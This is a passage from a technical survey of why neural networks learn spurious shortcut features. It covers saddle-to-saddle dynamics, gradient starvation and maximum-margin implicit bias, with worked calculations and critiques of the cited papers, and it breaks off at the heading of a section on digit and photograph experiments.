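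$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = 2\eta\,w_i\,(s_i-w_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the value that fits the target. The product grows exponentially from almost nothing, which has little effect on the loss for a long time, then rises quickly and levels off at $s_i$.

Suppose the target is $z_1+\tfrac12z_2$ and both products start at one millionth. When the first product has reached 95% of its final value, the second is still below 1% of its own. A linear model with one weight per feature would learn both at the same speed, because their eigenvalues are equal. Small initial weights therefore separate learning into stages and change the order in which the network learns features, since a feature's covariance with the target now directly affects its learning speed.

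*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which the loss alternates between plateaus and drops. The point where all weights are zero is a saddle, meaning the gradient is zero there but the loss falls in some directions. Training stays near this saddle until the weights align with an escape direction, and then the loss drops suddenly. If the resulting network is still too simple to fit the data, training approaches another saddle and the process repeats.

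In deeper networks, the length of the first plateau depends much more strongly on the initial size of the weights, $\theta$. Once the weights point along an escape direction, the time to leave the saddle grows with the logarithm of $1/\theta$ in a two-layer network. In a four-layer network it grows as $1/\theta^2$, so making the initial weights ten times smaller makes this time about a hundred times longer.

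The main theorem concerns the fastest escape direction of a deep ReLU network. In its deeper layers, each weight matrix is close to rank one, which means that it passes on essentially one combination of its inputs. More precisely, at layer $\ell$ the share of the squared singular values that lies outside the largest one is at most

$$\frac{8c}{\sqrt{\ell}-c},$$

where $c$ depends on the data and the escape speed. Bantzis and colleagues also give an example whose first layer needs rank two, so the result does not extend to every layer. A network near this direction would compute something close to a single score for each image. The theorem doesn't determine whether that score reflects the bird, the background or both.

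The bound is loose for networks of practical depth. A share cannot exceed one, so the bound is informative only when $\ell>81c^2$. If the escape speed is half its theoretical maximum, that requires more than about 450 layers. The theorem also assumes very small initial weights and does not prove that training always takes the fastest direction. Bantzis and colleagues prove nothing about later saddles and only conjecture that deep ReLU networks pass through a sequence of them.

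### A few directions for many hidden units

For networks with two layers, Tsoy and Konstantinov characterize the directions that appear first. While all weights are tiny, the remaining error is close to 0.5 on every example, whatever the individual hidden units compute. The units therefore hardly affect each other, and each one follows the function

$$G(v) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x_i),$$

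which measures how well a unit with input weights $v$ matches the labels. Units whose directions maximize $|G|$ among vectors of length one grow fastest. Because the growth is exponential, all other units are negligible by the time these become large enough to matter. The network then behaves like a much smaller one, with one unit for each maximizing direction, however many hidden units it has.

This conclusion depends on a two-layer network, very small initial weights, infinitely small training steps and some technical conditions, including a slightly smoothed ReLU and an odd number of input dimensions. It holds for almost any data, whereas earlier proofs, such as that of Morwani and colleagues, required linearly separable or one-dimensional data. The units keep their directions as the weights grow to ordinary size, provided that no training example is perpendicular to a maximizing direction.

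Tsoy and Konstantinov's result for the end of training is narrower. They show that, for data with an exclusive-or pattern, the bias grows stronger as the loss approaches zero, assuming that a network with four hidden units converges in a particular way. They checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new data, and their experiments on MNIST-CIFAR support this. Morwani and colleagues measured a late drop in effective rank, which is consistent with these findings.

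### A linear shortcut against an exclusive-or

LaBonte and Muthukumar follow a core and a spurious feature through most of the training of a nonlinear network. Each input consists of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is $y=-x_1x_2$, so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they are equal. This exclusive-or (XOR) is the core feature. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples and its opposite in the remaining minority. In this part, $\lambda$ is no longer an eigenvalue. The other numbers are noise. The spurious feature changes the mean of each class, while the core feature appears only in the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The argument from low-order statistics therefore also predicts that the network learns the spurious feature first.

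The network has one hidden layer of $p$ ReLU units,

$$f(x)=\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p}a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x).$$

LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers together with stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, drawing new examples for every batch. Each $w_j$ starts in a random direction with a small length $\theta$, and each $a_j$ starts at $+\theta$ or $-\theta$.

The network learns the spurious feature faster at first because all majority examples push a unit's weight on $x_3$ in the same direction. To detect XOR, a unit can respond to $x_1-x_2$, which is +2 or −2 equally often when the label is +1 and 0 when it is −1. The effects of +2 and −2 cancel unless one value switches the ReLU unit on and the other switches it off. This is rare early in training because the noise mostly determines whether a unit is on. A similar cancellation keeps the slab weight small in the theorem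 by Shah and colleagues.

Training goes through three phases, whose lengths the table gives up to constant factors.

| Phase | Number of steps | Weight on the spurious feature | Weights on XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | $\sqrt{\log d}\,/\,(\eta\sqrt d)$ | takes the same sign as the unit's output weight | stay very small |
| Ib | $\log\log d\,/\,\eta$ | grows exponentially | also grow, but from a much smaller start |
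| II | $\big(\log d/\log\log d+\log(1/\theta)\big)/\eta$ | keeps growing, but more slowly | almost stop growing |

In phase Ib, the spurious feature does not yet hold back the core feature. Both can grow exponentially, but the spurious feature also receives a direct push that is larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions follow $x_3$ on nearly all inputs.

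In phase II, the two features compete. The margin is now close to $+\bar\gamma$ on typical majority examples and $-\bar\gamma$ on typical minority examples. Each step changes the spurious weight $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ by about

$$\eta\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}\left(1-\lambda-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}}\right).$$

A gradient step changes the XOR weights by at most about $\eta\,e^{-\bar\gamma}\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}^2\,\lVert w_{\mathrm{sig}}\rVert$, plus a very small extra term, where $\lVert w_{\mathrm{sig}}\rVert$ is the current size of those weights. The factor $e^{-\bar\gamma}$ reflects the error that remains on the majority examples, so this is a case of gradient starvation.

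By the theorem, with probability close to 1, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as $d$ grows. This holds at a point in training when the network would have learned XOR if $x_3$ had carried no information, up to a small factor for some initial weights. The theorem does not cover longer training.

The most important assumption is that the minority share is much smaller than $1/\log d$, so it vanishes as the inputs become longer. By the end of phase II, the error on majority examples has fallen to about $1/\log d$. If the minority share were larger than this, the minority's errors would start to push the spurious weight back down. The first two phases do not need this assumption. The proof also requires small initial weights, large batches and inputs of ±1. It covers only two-layer networks with one feature of each kind.

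For a fixed minority share $\lambda$, LaBonte and Muthukumar give a calculation for one idealized unit instead of a full proof. The spurious feature's margin settles at $\gamma^*=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, where the gradients from the majority and minority groups balance. At $\lambda=0.05$ this is 2.94, which is also the best weight for a Waterbirds model that uses only the background. The error remaining in both groups makes the XOR weight grow exponentially at the rate $R=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$. The next table shows how long an XOR weight that starts at 0.001 takes to overtake the spurious weight.

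| Minority share | Margin $\gamma^*$ | Growth rate $R$ | Time to overtake, in units of $1/\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.014 | 571 |

By this calculation, a shortcut that is sometimes wrong delays learning of the core feature but does not prevent it. In simulations with a larger minority share, the hidden units split into two sets, one for each feature, and the set for the spurious feature remained after the network had learned XOR. The calculation ignores interactions between units and assumes an unlimited supply of new examples. A network that sees the same few exceptions repeatedly can memorize them instead of learning the core feature.

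The size of the initial weights also affects which feature the network learns first on these data. Among directions that combine the spurious feature with $x_1-x_2$, Tsoy and Konstantinov's function $G$ is largest for the spurious feature alone when the minority share is below 12.5%. Above that share, it is largest for a mixture weighted mostly toward XOR. If $d$ is fixed and the initial weights are small enough, the first units to grow should therefore respond to XOR when the minority share is, say, 20%. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, the spurious feature leads early for any fixed minority share below one half. The results are compatible because $d$ grows in LaBonte and Muthukumar's setting, where XOR starts later and the initial weights are not small enough for it to catch up before the spurious feature dominates the predictions.

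## Theory of gradient starvation: why the second feature stops being learned

Gradient starvation means that learning a fast feature slows the learning of another. If the network learned each feature independently, a slow feature would only need more time. A calculation with two features separates gradient starvation from the difference in their learning speeds.

### A worked example

Suppose the training set is a single example, repeated many times, with the label +1. It has two features, with values of 4 and 1, and either one is enough to predict the label. A linear model computes the logit $f = 4w_1 + w_2$ from weights that start at zero. With $r = 1/(1+e^f)$ for the remaining error, a learning rate of one and very small steps, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss gives

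$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 4r, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = r, \qquad \frac{df}{dt} = 17r.$$

The solution satisfies $f + e^f - 1 = 17t$, so the logit reaches 4 at $t \approx 3.39$. The table compares this model with one trained on the weak feature alone for the same amount of time.

| At $t \approx 3.39$ | Both features | Weak feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature's share of the logit | 3.76 | – |
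| Weak feature's share of the logit | 0.24 | 1.17 |
| Remaining error | 0.018 | 0.24 |

The strong feature always contributes 16 times as much as the weak one, because a feature's contribution grows with the square of its value. This ratio reflects only the difference in learning speed. Starvation is the further reduction in the weak feature's contribution when it is trained with the strong one. After 3.39 units of time, the weak feature contributes 1.17 if trained alone but only 0.24 if trained with the strong one, because the pull on its weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018. Its contribution keeps growing, but would take about 25 million units of time to reach 1.17 alongside the strong feature.

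If the strong feature reverses after training, the logit becomes $-3.76 + 0.24 \approx -3.5$, and the model gives the wrong class a probability of 97%. The model trained on the weak feature alone would still give the correct class a probability of 76%.

Under squared error with a target of 1, the gradient becomes zero once the logit reaches the target. The weak feature's share of the logit then stays at 1/17, however long training continues. The hinge loss gives the same result.

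### Frequent features and rare ones

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" in a setting where features differ in frequency. In the paper's model, every example of one class has a feature $x_1$, and a fraction $\lambda$ of them also have a feature $x_2$. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so the presence of either one identifies the class with certainty.

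The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be a unit's responses to the frequent and the rare feature, and $z$ its output weight. They grow at the rates

$$\alpha' = \frac{\lambda z}{1+e^{z(\alpha+\beta)}} + \frac{(1-\lambda)z}{1+e^{z\alpha}}, \qquad \beta' = \frac{\lambda z}{1+e^{z(\alpha+\beta)}}.$$

The frequent feature's response $\alpha$ appears in the denominator of $\beta'$, so learning the frequent feature slows the rare one.

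Suppose training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that an input with only the rare feature then gets a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}.$$

If the required confidence is 99.99%, the bound is 72% when one example in ten has the rare feature and 52% when one in a hundred does. A probability of 72% is still a correct answer, given with low confidence, although the paper describes such a network as unable to classify the rare feature.

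The bound limits the rare feature's logit to at most $\lambda$ times the frequent one's. This is the ratio we would see if both features shared the same remaining error and differed only in frequency, so the bound also does not measure starvation itself. Starvation can only push the probability further below the bound. The proof requires linearly separable data, hidden units that respond to only one class from the start, and a head start for the frequent feature, though an appendix relaxes some of these conditions.

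Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats and trained a network to tell them apart. Its accuracy was 100% on modified test images but 43.2% on the original ones, so the network depended on brightness. The brightness change affected every image and every pixel within it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a feature's frequency from that of its size. They also did not measure the gradients for whiskers or ears.

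The paper presents starvation as partly useful, because a network that learns frequent features first tends to ignore the peculiarities of individual examples. However, it also ignores rare features that are informative.

### Feature, strength and response

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, replaced frequency with a more general notion of strength. They use the neural tangent kernel, so the network is linear in its weights $\theta$. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the training examples' logits, and $Y$ the diagonal matrix of the labels ±1. Any such product has a singular value decomposition,

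$$Y\Phi = U S V^{\top}.$$

Feature $j$ is the $j$-th row of $V^{\top}$, a direction in parameter space. Its strength $s_j$ is the $j$-th diagonal entry of $S$. $U_{ij}$ is the feature's weight in example $i$, and is positive if the feature points to the correct label for that example. The network's response to the feature, $z_j = \sum_i U_{ij}\,y_i f(x_i)$, is the sum of the examples' margins $y_i f(x_i)$, weighted by $U_{ij}$.

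Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

where $z_j^*$ is the response at the end of training. In words, making one feature stronger reduces the final response to the other.

The definition needs training to have an endpoint. Cross-entropy has no finite minimum on separable data, so Pezeshki and colleagues add a weight penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. (Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.) They then rewrite the problem with one dual variable $\alpha_i$ per example, which at the optimum equals that example's remaining error. The dual variables follow

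$$\dot\alpha = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\alpha\,U S^2 U^{\top}\right).$$

The logarithm pulls each error toward 0.5 independently. The second term lowers the errors, and the off-diagonal entries of $US^2U^{\top}$ make each example's error depend on the others'. This coupling vanishes if all strengths are equal, or if each feature occurs in only one example. At the optimum, the responses are $z^* = \frac1\lambda S^2U^{\top}\alpha^*$, so a feature's response is small if the examples that contain it have small errors.

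### The starvation theorem and its limits

The main theorem concerns two features, each associated mostly with its own group of examples. The stronger feature also helps slightly to classify the weaker feature's examples, by an amount $\delta$ that the proof assumes is small. Strengthening the stronger feature then lowers the network's final response to the weaker one, because it reduces the error on the examples from which the network would otherwise have learned the weaker feature.

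The derivative in the proof is proportional to $-\delta$, so its sign depends on the direction of the overlap. If the stronger feature points to the wrong label on the other examples, the derivative changes sign and the weaker feature's response increases to compensate.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two data points and two features. They hold one feature's strength at 2 and raise the other's from 2 to 6. As they do, the response to the stronger feature rises and the response to the weaker one falls. The proof covers only small coupling, but the coupling in this example is 0.6, so the effect also occurs outside the range of the proof.

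The theory describes the endpoint of training rather than the path to it. Gradient descent on the weights may follow a different path from the dual equation, but both end at the same solution. In the kernel approximation, the penalized loss has only one minimum, so any optimizer that reaches it leaves the weaker feature with the same response. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that the gradient starvation paper does not explicitly show gradients diminishing over the iterations.

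The formal features also differ from the features a person would name. In the worked example, both features have the same values in every copy of the example, so the decomposition merges them into one direction, and the definition cannot describe one starving the other. With squared error and a fixed kernel, the responses do not affect each other, so the definition rules out starvation, yet the weak feature in the worked example still ends at 1/17 of the logit. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on squared error are more robust because they avoid starvation, but Hermann and colleagues found a large shortcut bias with that loss.

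Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" confounds predictivity with availability. A direction is stronger if it is larger in each example or appears in more examples, and a feature that appears in more examples can classify more of them. But formally, the strengths do not depend on the labels, because multiplying rows of a matrix by −1 does not change its singular values. The relation to the label is in $U$, which the theorem holds fixed, so the theorem cannot be used to predict what happens when the stronger feature is also the less predictive one, as is usual with shortcuts.

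### The two-moons demonstration

Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points that form interlocking crescents in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. They then shifted the points slightly to leave a gap of 0.1 between the classes. This time the network classified the points almost entirely by the horizontal axis, with a nearly straight boundary that passed close to many of them.

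The vertical axis carries about the same information in both arrangements, but the shift changes how much error remains once the network uses the horizontal axis. If the classes overlap horizontally, some points stay misclassified until the network uses the vertical axis. Once there is a gap, the network can bring the error on every point close to zero with the horizontal axis alone. This comparison is more informative than a single experiment in which a network ignores a complex feature, because a small change in the data determines whether the network ignores it.

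Spectral decoupling, a penalty on the logits that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from their theory, restored the curved boundary, but longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and Adam did not. They also tracked the responses to two of the formal features, and after the shift one rose while the other fell. A network of this size learns new features during training, so the demonstration suggests that starvation is not limited to the kernel approximation. However, the demonstration has only two input dimensions, where a person can see what the network fails to use.

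### Why linear models can seem unbiased

The worked example uses a linear model, which is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' proof that linear networks have no availability bias because the two results concern different quantities. A linear model that gave one feature 16 times the influence of another would still count as unbiased under their theorem.

The linear networks that Hermann and colleagues trained were also nearly unbiased in practice, because the best fit to noisy data cancels a feature's amplification. The same happens with cross-entropy if the classes overlap, because the loss then has a finite optimum.

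Suppose a strong feature with values ±4 predicts the right label 90% of the time and a weak feature with values ±1 does so 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. At the optimum, they contribute $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ and $\log 19 \approx 2.94$ to the logit, so the model follows the weak feature when the two disagree. Replacing ±4 with ±400 doesn't change these contributions. At the start of training, however, the strong feature's contribution grows about 14 times as fast as the weak one's, so if training stops early enough, the model follows the strong feature when they disagree.

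On separable data, the logits can grow without bound, so the loss never reaches an optimum at which feature scale would cancel. In the worked example, the ratio of 16 to 1 holds throughout training. Weight decay makes scale matter even on overlapping classes, because a larger feature needs a smaller weight and so incurs a smaller penalty. This is how feature strength affects the optimum that Pezeshki and colleagues analyze.

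Linear models are thus free of the bias only when the classes overlap, training reaches the optimum, and no penalty favors small weights. The noise must also grow with the signal. If only the signal grows, the feature becomes more reliable and should influence the prediction more.

Overparameterized networks usually fall outside these conditions, because they can separate their training data even when no recognizable feature always predicts the label. But separability is not the only cause of the preference for shortcut features. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found that the preference remained in linear networks even when the output margin was controlled.

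### Slower or never

How long starvation lasts depends on how often the fast feature is wrong. *Complexity Matters* (2024) considers a spurious feature that agrees with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of the training examples. Once a model uses this feature as well as possible, the gradient toward the core feature is smaller by a factor of

$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

than it would be without the spurious correlation. At 95% agreement, the factor is 0.19, the same reduction that the Waterbirds counts give for the push toward the bird. At 99% it is 0.04, and at 100% it is zero, so only a perfect shortcut removes the gradient altogether.

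The formula compares gradients at one moment and no longer applies once the model has memorized the exceptions.

Starvation-like behavior also occurs in analyses that do not fix the kernel. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that, after a certain number of steps, the weights of a two-layer convolutional network have learned the spurious feature, while their alignment with the core feature is still close to its initial value. At that point, test accuracy equals the rate at which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Like LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, this result describes the network at one stage of training and does not establish what longer training would do.

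### Tests in recent networks

Since 2025, the term "gradient starvation" has spread faster than tests of the mechanism, and some papers use it for other problems. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) applies it to language models, arguing without testing it experimentally that common, easy words use up the training signal before the model learns rare, important ones. The argument assumes that easy words produce much larger gradients than hard ones, but a word that the model already predicts well produces almost no gradient. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses the term for the lack of a training signal when reinforcement learning compares several equally bad answers, which doesn't involve a second feature.

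*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* reports that image networks learned from either a few low-frequency cues or many high-frequency ones, and often relied on the low-frequency cues even though the high-frequency ones were more predictive. Gradient starvation would produce this pattern, but so would other causes of a preference for simple features.

*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) provides more direct evidence by measuring gradients in networks that combine several kinds of data about items in a graph. In a network with one shared loss, the gradient reaching the weaker, visual input quickly shrank. Giving that input a separate path briefly raised its gradient, but it then fell again. The paper attributes this second decline to the dominant input having already reduced the shared error. Adding a separate loss for each input kept the visual gradient from vanishing.

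This matches the predicted sequence, but gradients shrink in any network that learns its task. There is no comparison with a network trained on the visual input alone, like the last column of the worked example's table. The separate loss also supplies its own gradient, so we would expect it to succeed whether or not starvation caused the original decline.

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, tested the idea by training a small transformer on synthetic programs. It had to learn both punctuation-like symbols and which earlier variable a later line refers to. The transformer learned the variable references sooner when they masked the gradients from the symbols, and also when they removed the symbols from the programs. Adding noise to the gradients from the variables delayed learning, but almost any theory would predict that.

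Zhao and Du propose a different mechanism from the one in the worked example. A transformer's attention divides a fixed total weight among earlier tokens, and the gradient for a token's attention score is proportional to the weight the token already has. If a symbol's score exceeds the correct variable's by 5, the variable gets a weight of at most about 0.007, so its score hardly changes even when the loss is high. In gradient starvation as Pezeshki and colleagues describe it, by contrast, the gradient is small because the error is small.

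The symbols and variables are also mostly separate prediction targets, rather than two features that predict the same label. The interventions therefore support the broader claim that learning one kind of structure can delay learning another. Early in training, the gradients on symbols and variables were similar in size, which fits the proposed account poorly because Zhao and Du's argument from the curvature of the loss predicts that the symbols' gradients should dominate.

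Zhao and Du also examined saved versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. They measured how closely the gradient for its attention weights aligned with the direction that would link a variable to its definition. The alignment was near zero at first, rose briefly around step 5,000, fell again, and then increased steadily from about step 20,000. Since they did not retrain Pythia without the competing symbols, the delay could have other causes. Both the small transformer and Pythia eventually learned the slower structure.

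## Theory of maximum-margin classifiers: why a sufficient core feature does not prevent a shortcut

Learning a shortcut weakens the training signal for the core feature, but some signal remains unless the shortcut is always right. This remaining signal does not guarantee that a model will drop the shortcut with more training, even if the core feature is always right. The theory of maximum-margin classifiers describes what a linear model approaches as training continues indefinitely, and that limit can still rely on a shortcut.

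### The limit of training on separable data

Suppose a linear model computes the logit $f(x) = w\cdot x$, and some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss (the cross-entropy loss for two classes) then moves the weights as

$$w(t) = \hat w\,\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \ \text{ such that } \ y_i\, w\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

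Here $t$ is the number of steps, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The weights grow without bound, but their direction converges to that of $\hat w$ from any starting point.

The vector $\hat w$ has the smallest norm of any weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and it is also the maximum-margin classifier. Multiplying $w$ by a positive constant doesn't change the predicted labels or the examples' distances from the boundary, so we can rescale any separating classifier until its smallest margin is exactly 1. The nearest example is then $1/\lVert w\rVert$ from the boundary, so the classifier with the smallest norm makes this distance largest.

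Gradient descent approaches this solution because, late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples nearest the decision boundary, called support vectors. The weights therefore end up as a sum of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients, which is the optimality condition for $\hat w$.

The direction converges very slowly. The training loss falls as $1/t$, but for almost every dataset the distance between the current direction and the final one falls only as $1/\log t$, so halving that distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

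*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) showed that the result extends to linear networks of any depth but fails for losses that fall off too slowly as the margin grows. For ReLU networks, Soudry and colleagues' theorem covers only special cases, such as training a single layer after the hidden units have stopped switching on and off. In one of their examples, Adam had not reached the maximum-margin solution after two million passes through the data. However, later proofs cited by Puli and colleagues, discussed below, show a similar bias for Adam.

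*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the convergence result to explain generalization, since standard bounds guarantee that classifiers with large margins do well on new data. But these bounds assume that the new data come from the training distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the convergence result to linear regression, where gradient descent can select the solution with the smallest weights. Gradient descent selects among separating classifiers only by the size of their weights, so it uses a feature that allows smaller weights whether or not that feature's correlation with the label will last.

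### Five conditions for an easy task

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, published at the ICLR conference in 2021, noted that existing explanations of shortcuts made the task hard in some way. The core feature was sometimes wrong, for example, or it required a more complex boundary than the spurious feature. They asked whether models would still fail on tasks that meet five conditions:

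1. The core features always determine the label.
2. The core features have the same distribution in training and in use.
3. Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature is independent of the core features.
4. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, $+B$ and $-B$.
5. The core and spurious features occupy separate input coordinates.

Each condition excludes a different cause of failure. To see why the fifth matters, suppose the input is $(y,\ y+s)$, where the spurious value $s$ is 0.5 or −0.5. The first coordinate is enough to determine the label, but the second also always has the right sign, and the maximum-margin classifier gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.4. Its prediction will be wrong if $s$ has the opposite sign to $y$ and a magnitude greater than 3.

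Nagarajan and colleagues produced a similar failure by adding a line to the third color channel of CIFAR-10 photographs, regardless of their class. When they made the line brighter at test time, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 27%. If they first erased the photograph from that channel, leaving only the line, changing the brightness had no effect.

The simplest task that meets all five conditions has one core feature, equal to $y$, and one spurious feature, equal to $yB$ with probability $p$ and $-yB$ otherwise. The four possible inputs resemble the four groups in Waterbirds. With weights $w_c$ and $w_s$, the margins must satisfy

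$$w_c + Bw_s \ge 1 \ \text{ (majority)}, \qquad w_c - Bw_s \ge 1 \ \text{ (minority)}.$$

Any nonzero $w_s$ requires $w_c$ to be above 1, so the smallest weights are $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$, and the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. The result is the same at 50% agreement and at 99.9%, because a single exception is enough to impose the constraint. Models trained on Waterbirds do use the background, even though the example seems to capture what matters about that dataset. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the difference to two properties of the training data, a geometric skew and a statistical skew.

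### Geometric skew

In the four-point example, a core weight that fits one example fits them all. Real images vary more. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, larger training sets required larger weights. They do not explain why, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples.

Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights on the core features that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and $w_{\min}$ the smallest that do so for the minority alone. Since the minority is small, $w_{\min}$ is usually much shorter than $w_{\text{all}}$. This difference is the geometric skew, and it makes a second strategy possible. A weight of $1/B$ on the spurious feature gives every majority example a margin of 1. It also subtracts 1 from every minority margin, so the core features have to contribute 2 there,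 which takes twice $w_{\min}$. If these core weights do not put any majority example on the wrong side, the total squared size is

$$\frac{1}{B^2} + 4\lVert w_{\min}\rVert^2, \quad\text{compared with}\quad \lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert^2 \text{ for the core features alone.}$$

When the first total is smaller, the maximum-margin classifier must use the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem gives limits on how much. For a task that meets the five conditions with $B=1$, it states that

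$$1 - 2\sqrt{r}\ \le\ w_s\ \le\ \frac{1}{r} - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}.$$

This simplified statement omits a term from the lower bound that is small when fitting every example with the core features takes large weights. If $r$ is close to zero, the spurious weight is about 1 or more. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers an example's margin by about 2, enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1. If $r = 1$, as in the four-point example, the upper bound is zero. The bounds are loose in between, and the lower one is uninformative unless $r$ is below 1/4. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the bounds as illustrating the effect of the skew rather than as precise estimates.

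### An example with an exact answer

An idealized case shows how the balance works out. Suppose the core components of the training examples are all orthogonal to each other. Giving one example a core margin of $m$ then adds $c\,m^2$ to the squared size of the weights and does nothing for the other examples. Let $b = Bw_s$ be the spurious feature's contribution to each majority margin. Majority examples need a further $1-b$ from their core components and minority examples need $1+b$, so the classifier minimizes

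$$c\,n_{\text{maj}}(1-b)^2 + c\,n_{\min}(1+b)^2 + \frac{b^2}{B^2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$b = \frac{c\,(n_{\text{maj}} - n_{\min})}{c\,n + 1/B^2},$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples. With $c = 0.01$, $B = 1$, and 90 majority and 10 minority examples, $b$ is 0.4. The squared size is 0.68, compared with 1 for the core features alone. With 50 examples in each group, $b$ is 0, since whatever the spurious feature saves on one half of the data it costs on the other.

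Adding data at the same 90/10 split increases reliance on the spurious feature. With 1,000 examples, $b$ rises to 0.73, and it approaches 0.8 as the training set grows, because one spurious weight helps classify every majority example while each new core component needs its own weight. The theorem's bounds are loose in this example. With a 5% minority and a very large training set, $b$ approaches 0.9, but the simplified bounds only place it between 0.05 and 3.5.

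This calculation shows why a preference for small weights favors the spurious feature, but it does not model generalization. If a new example's core component is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, the classifier has learned nothing about that component and can only use the spurious feature, however small $b$ is. Real waterbirds have similar bills and feet, so what a classifier learns from one bird helps it classify others.

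### Statistical skew

Real training stops after finitely many steps, and the imbalance between the groups then matters even when the final direction would ignore the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance the statistical skew. In the four-point example with $B=1$, training has an exact solution if we replace the logistic loss by the similar exponential loss, $e^{-m}$, and take very small steps from zero weights:

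$$w_c + w_s = \log(1+2pt), \qquad w_c - w_s = \log\big(1+2(1-p)t\big).$$

In the next table, the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time.

| Training time $t$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight / core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

At the start, the gradient on the spurious weight is 0.9 times the gradient on the core weight, as in the kernel analysis of two equally strong features. The spurious weight soon levels off at $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and does not decrease afterward. Its share of the prediction shrinks only because the core weight keeps growing logarithmically.

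Nagarajan and colleagues' second theorem extends this to any task that meets the five conditions, provided that the core features have the same distribution in the majority and minority examples. There is then no geometric skew. For large $t$, the ratio of the spurious feature's output to the core features' output lies between constant multiples of

$$\frac{1}{\log t}\,\log\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\log t}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

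Both are zero at 50% agreement and increase with $p$, so a stronger correlation takes longer to wear off.

A lingering spurious weight does not always cause errors. In the table, the core weight is larger at every time, so the classifier labels all four points correctly. Errors require another condition, such as a spurious feature that takes larger values in deployment than in training, or core features that the model has learned less well.

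The usual rule of stopping training when validation loss is lowest can also leave more of the spurious weight in place. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its validation loss rose from 0.52 after 50 epochs to 1.18 after 4,000, while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The loss rose because the growing weights increased the penalty on images the network still misclassified. Under the usual rule, training would have ended well before the classifier stopped improving.

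### Tests on digits and photographs

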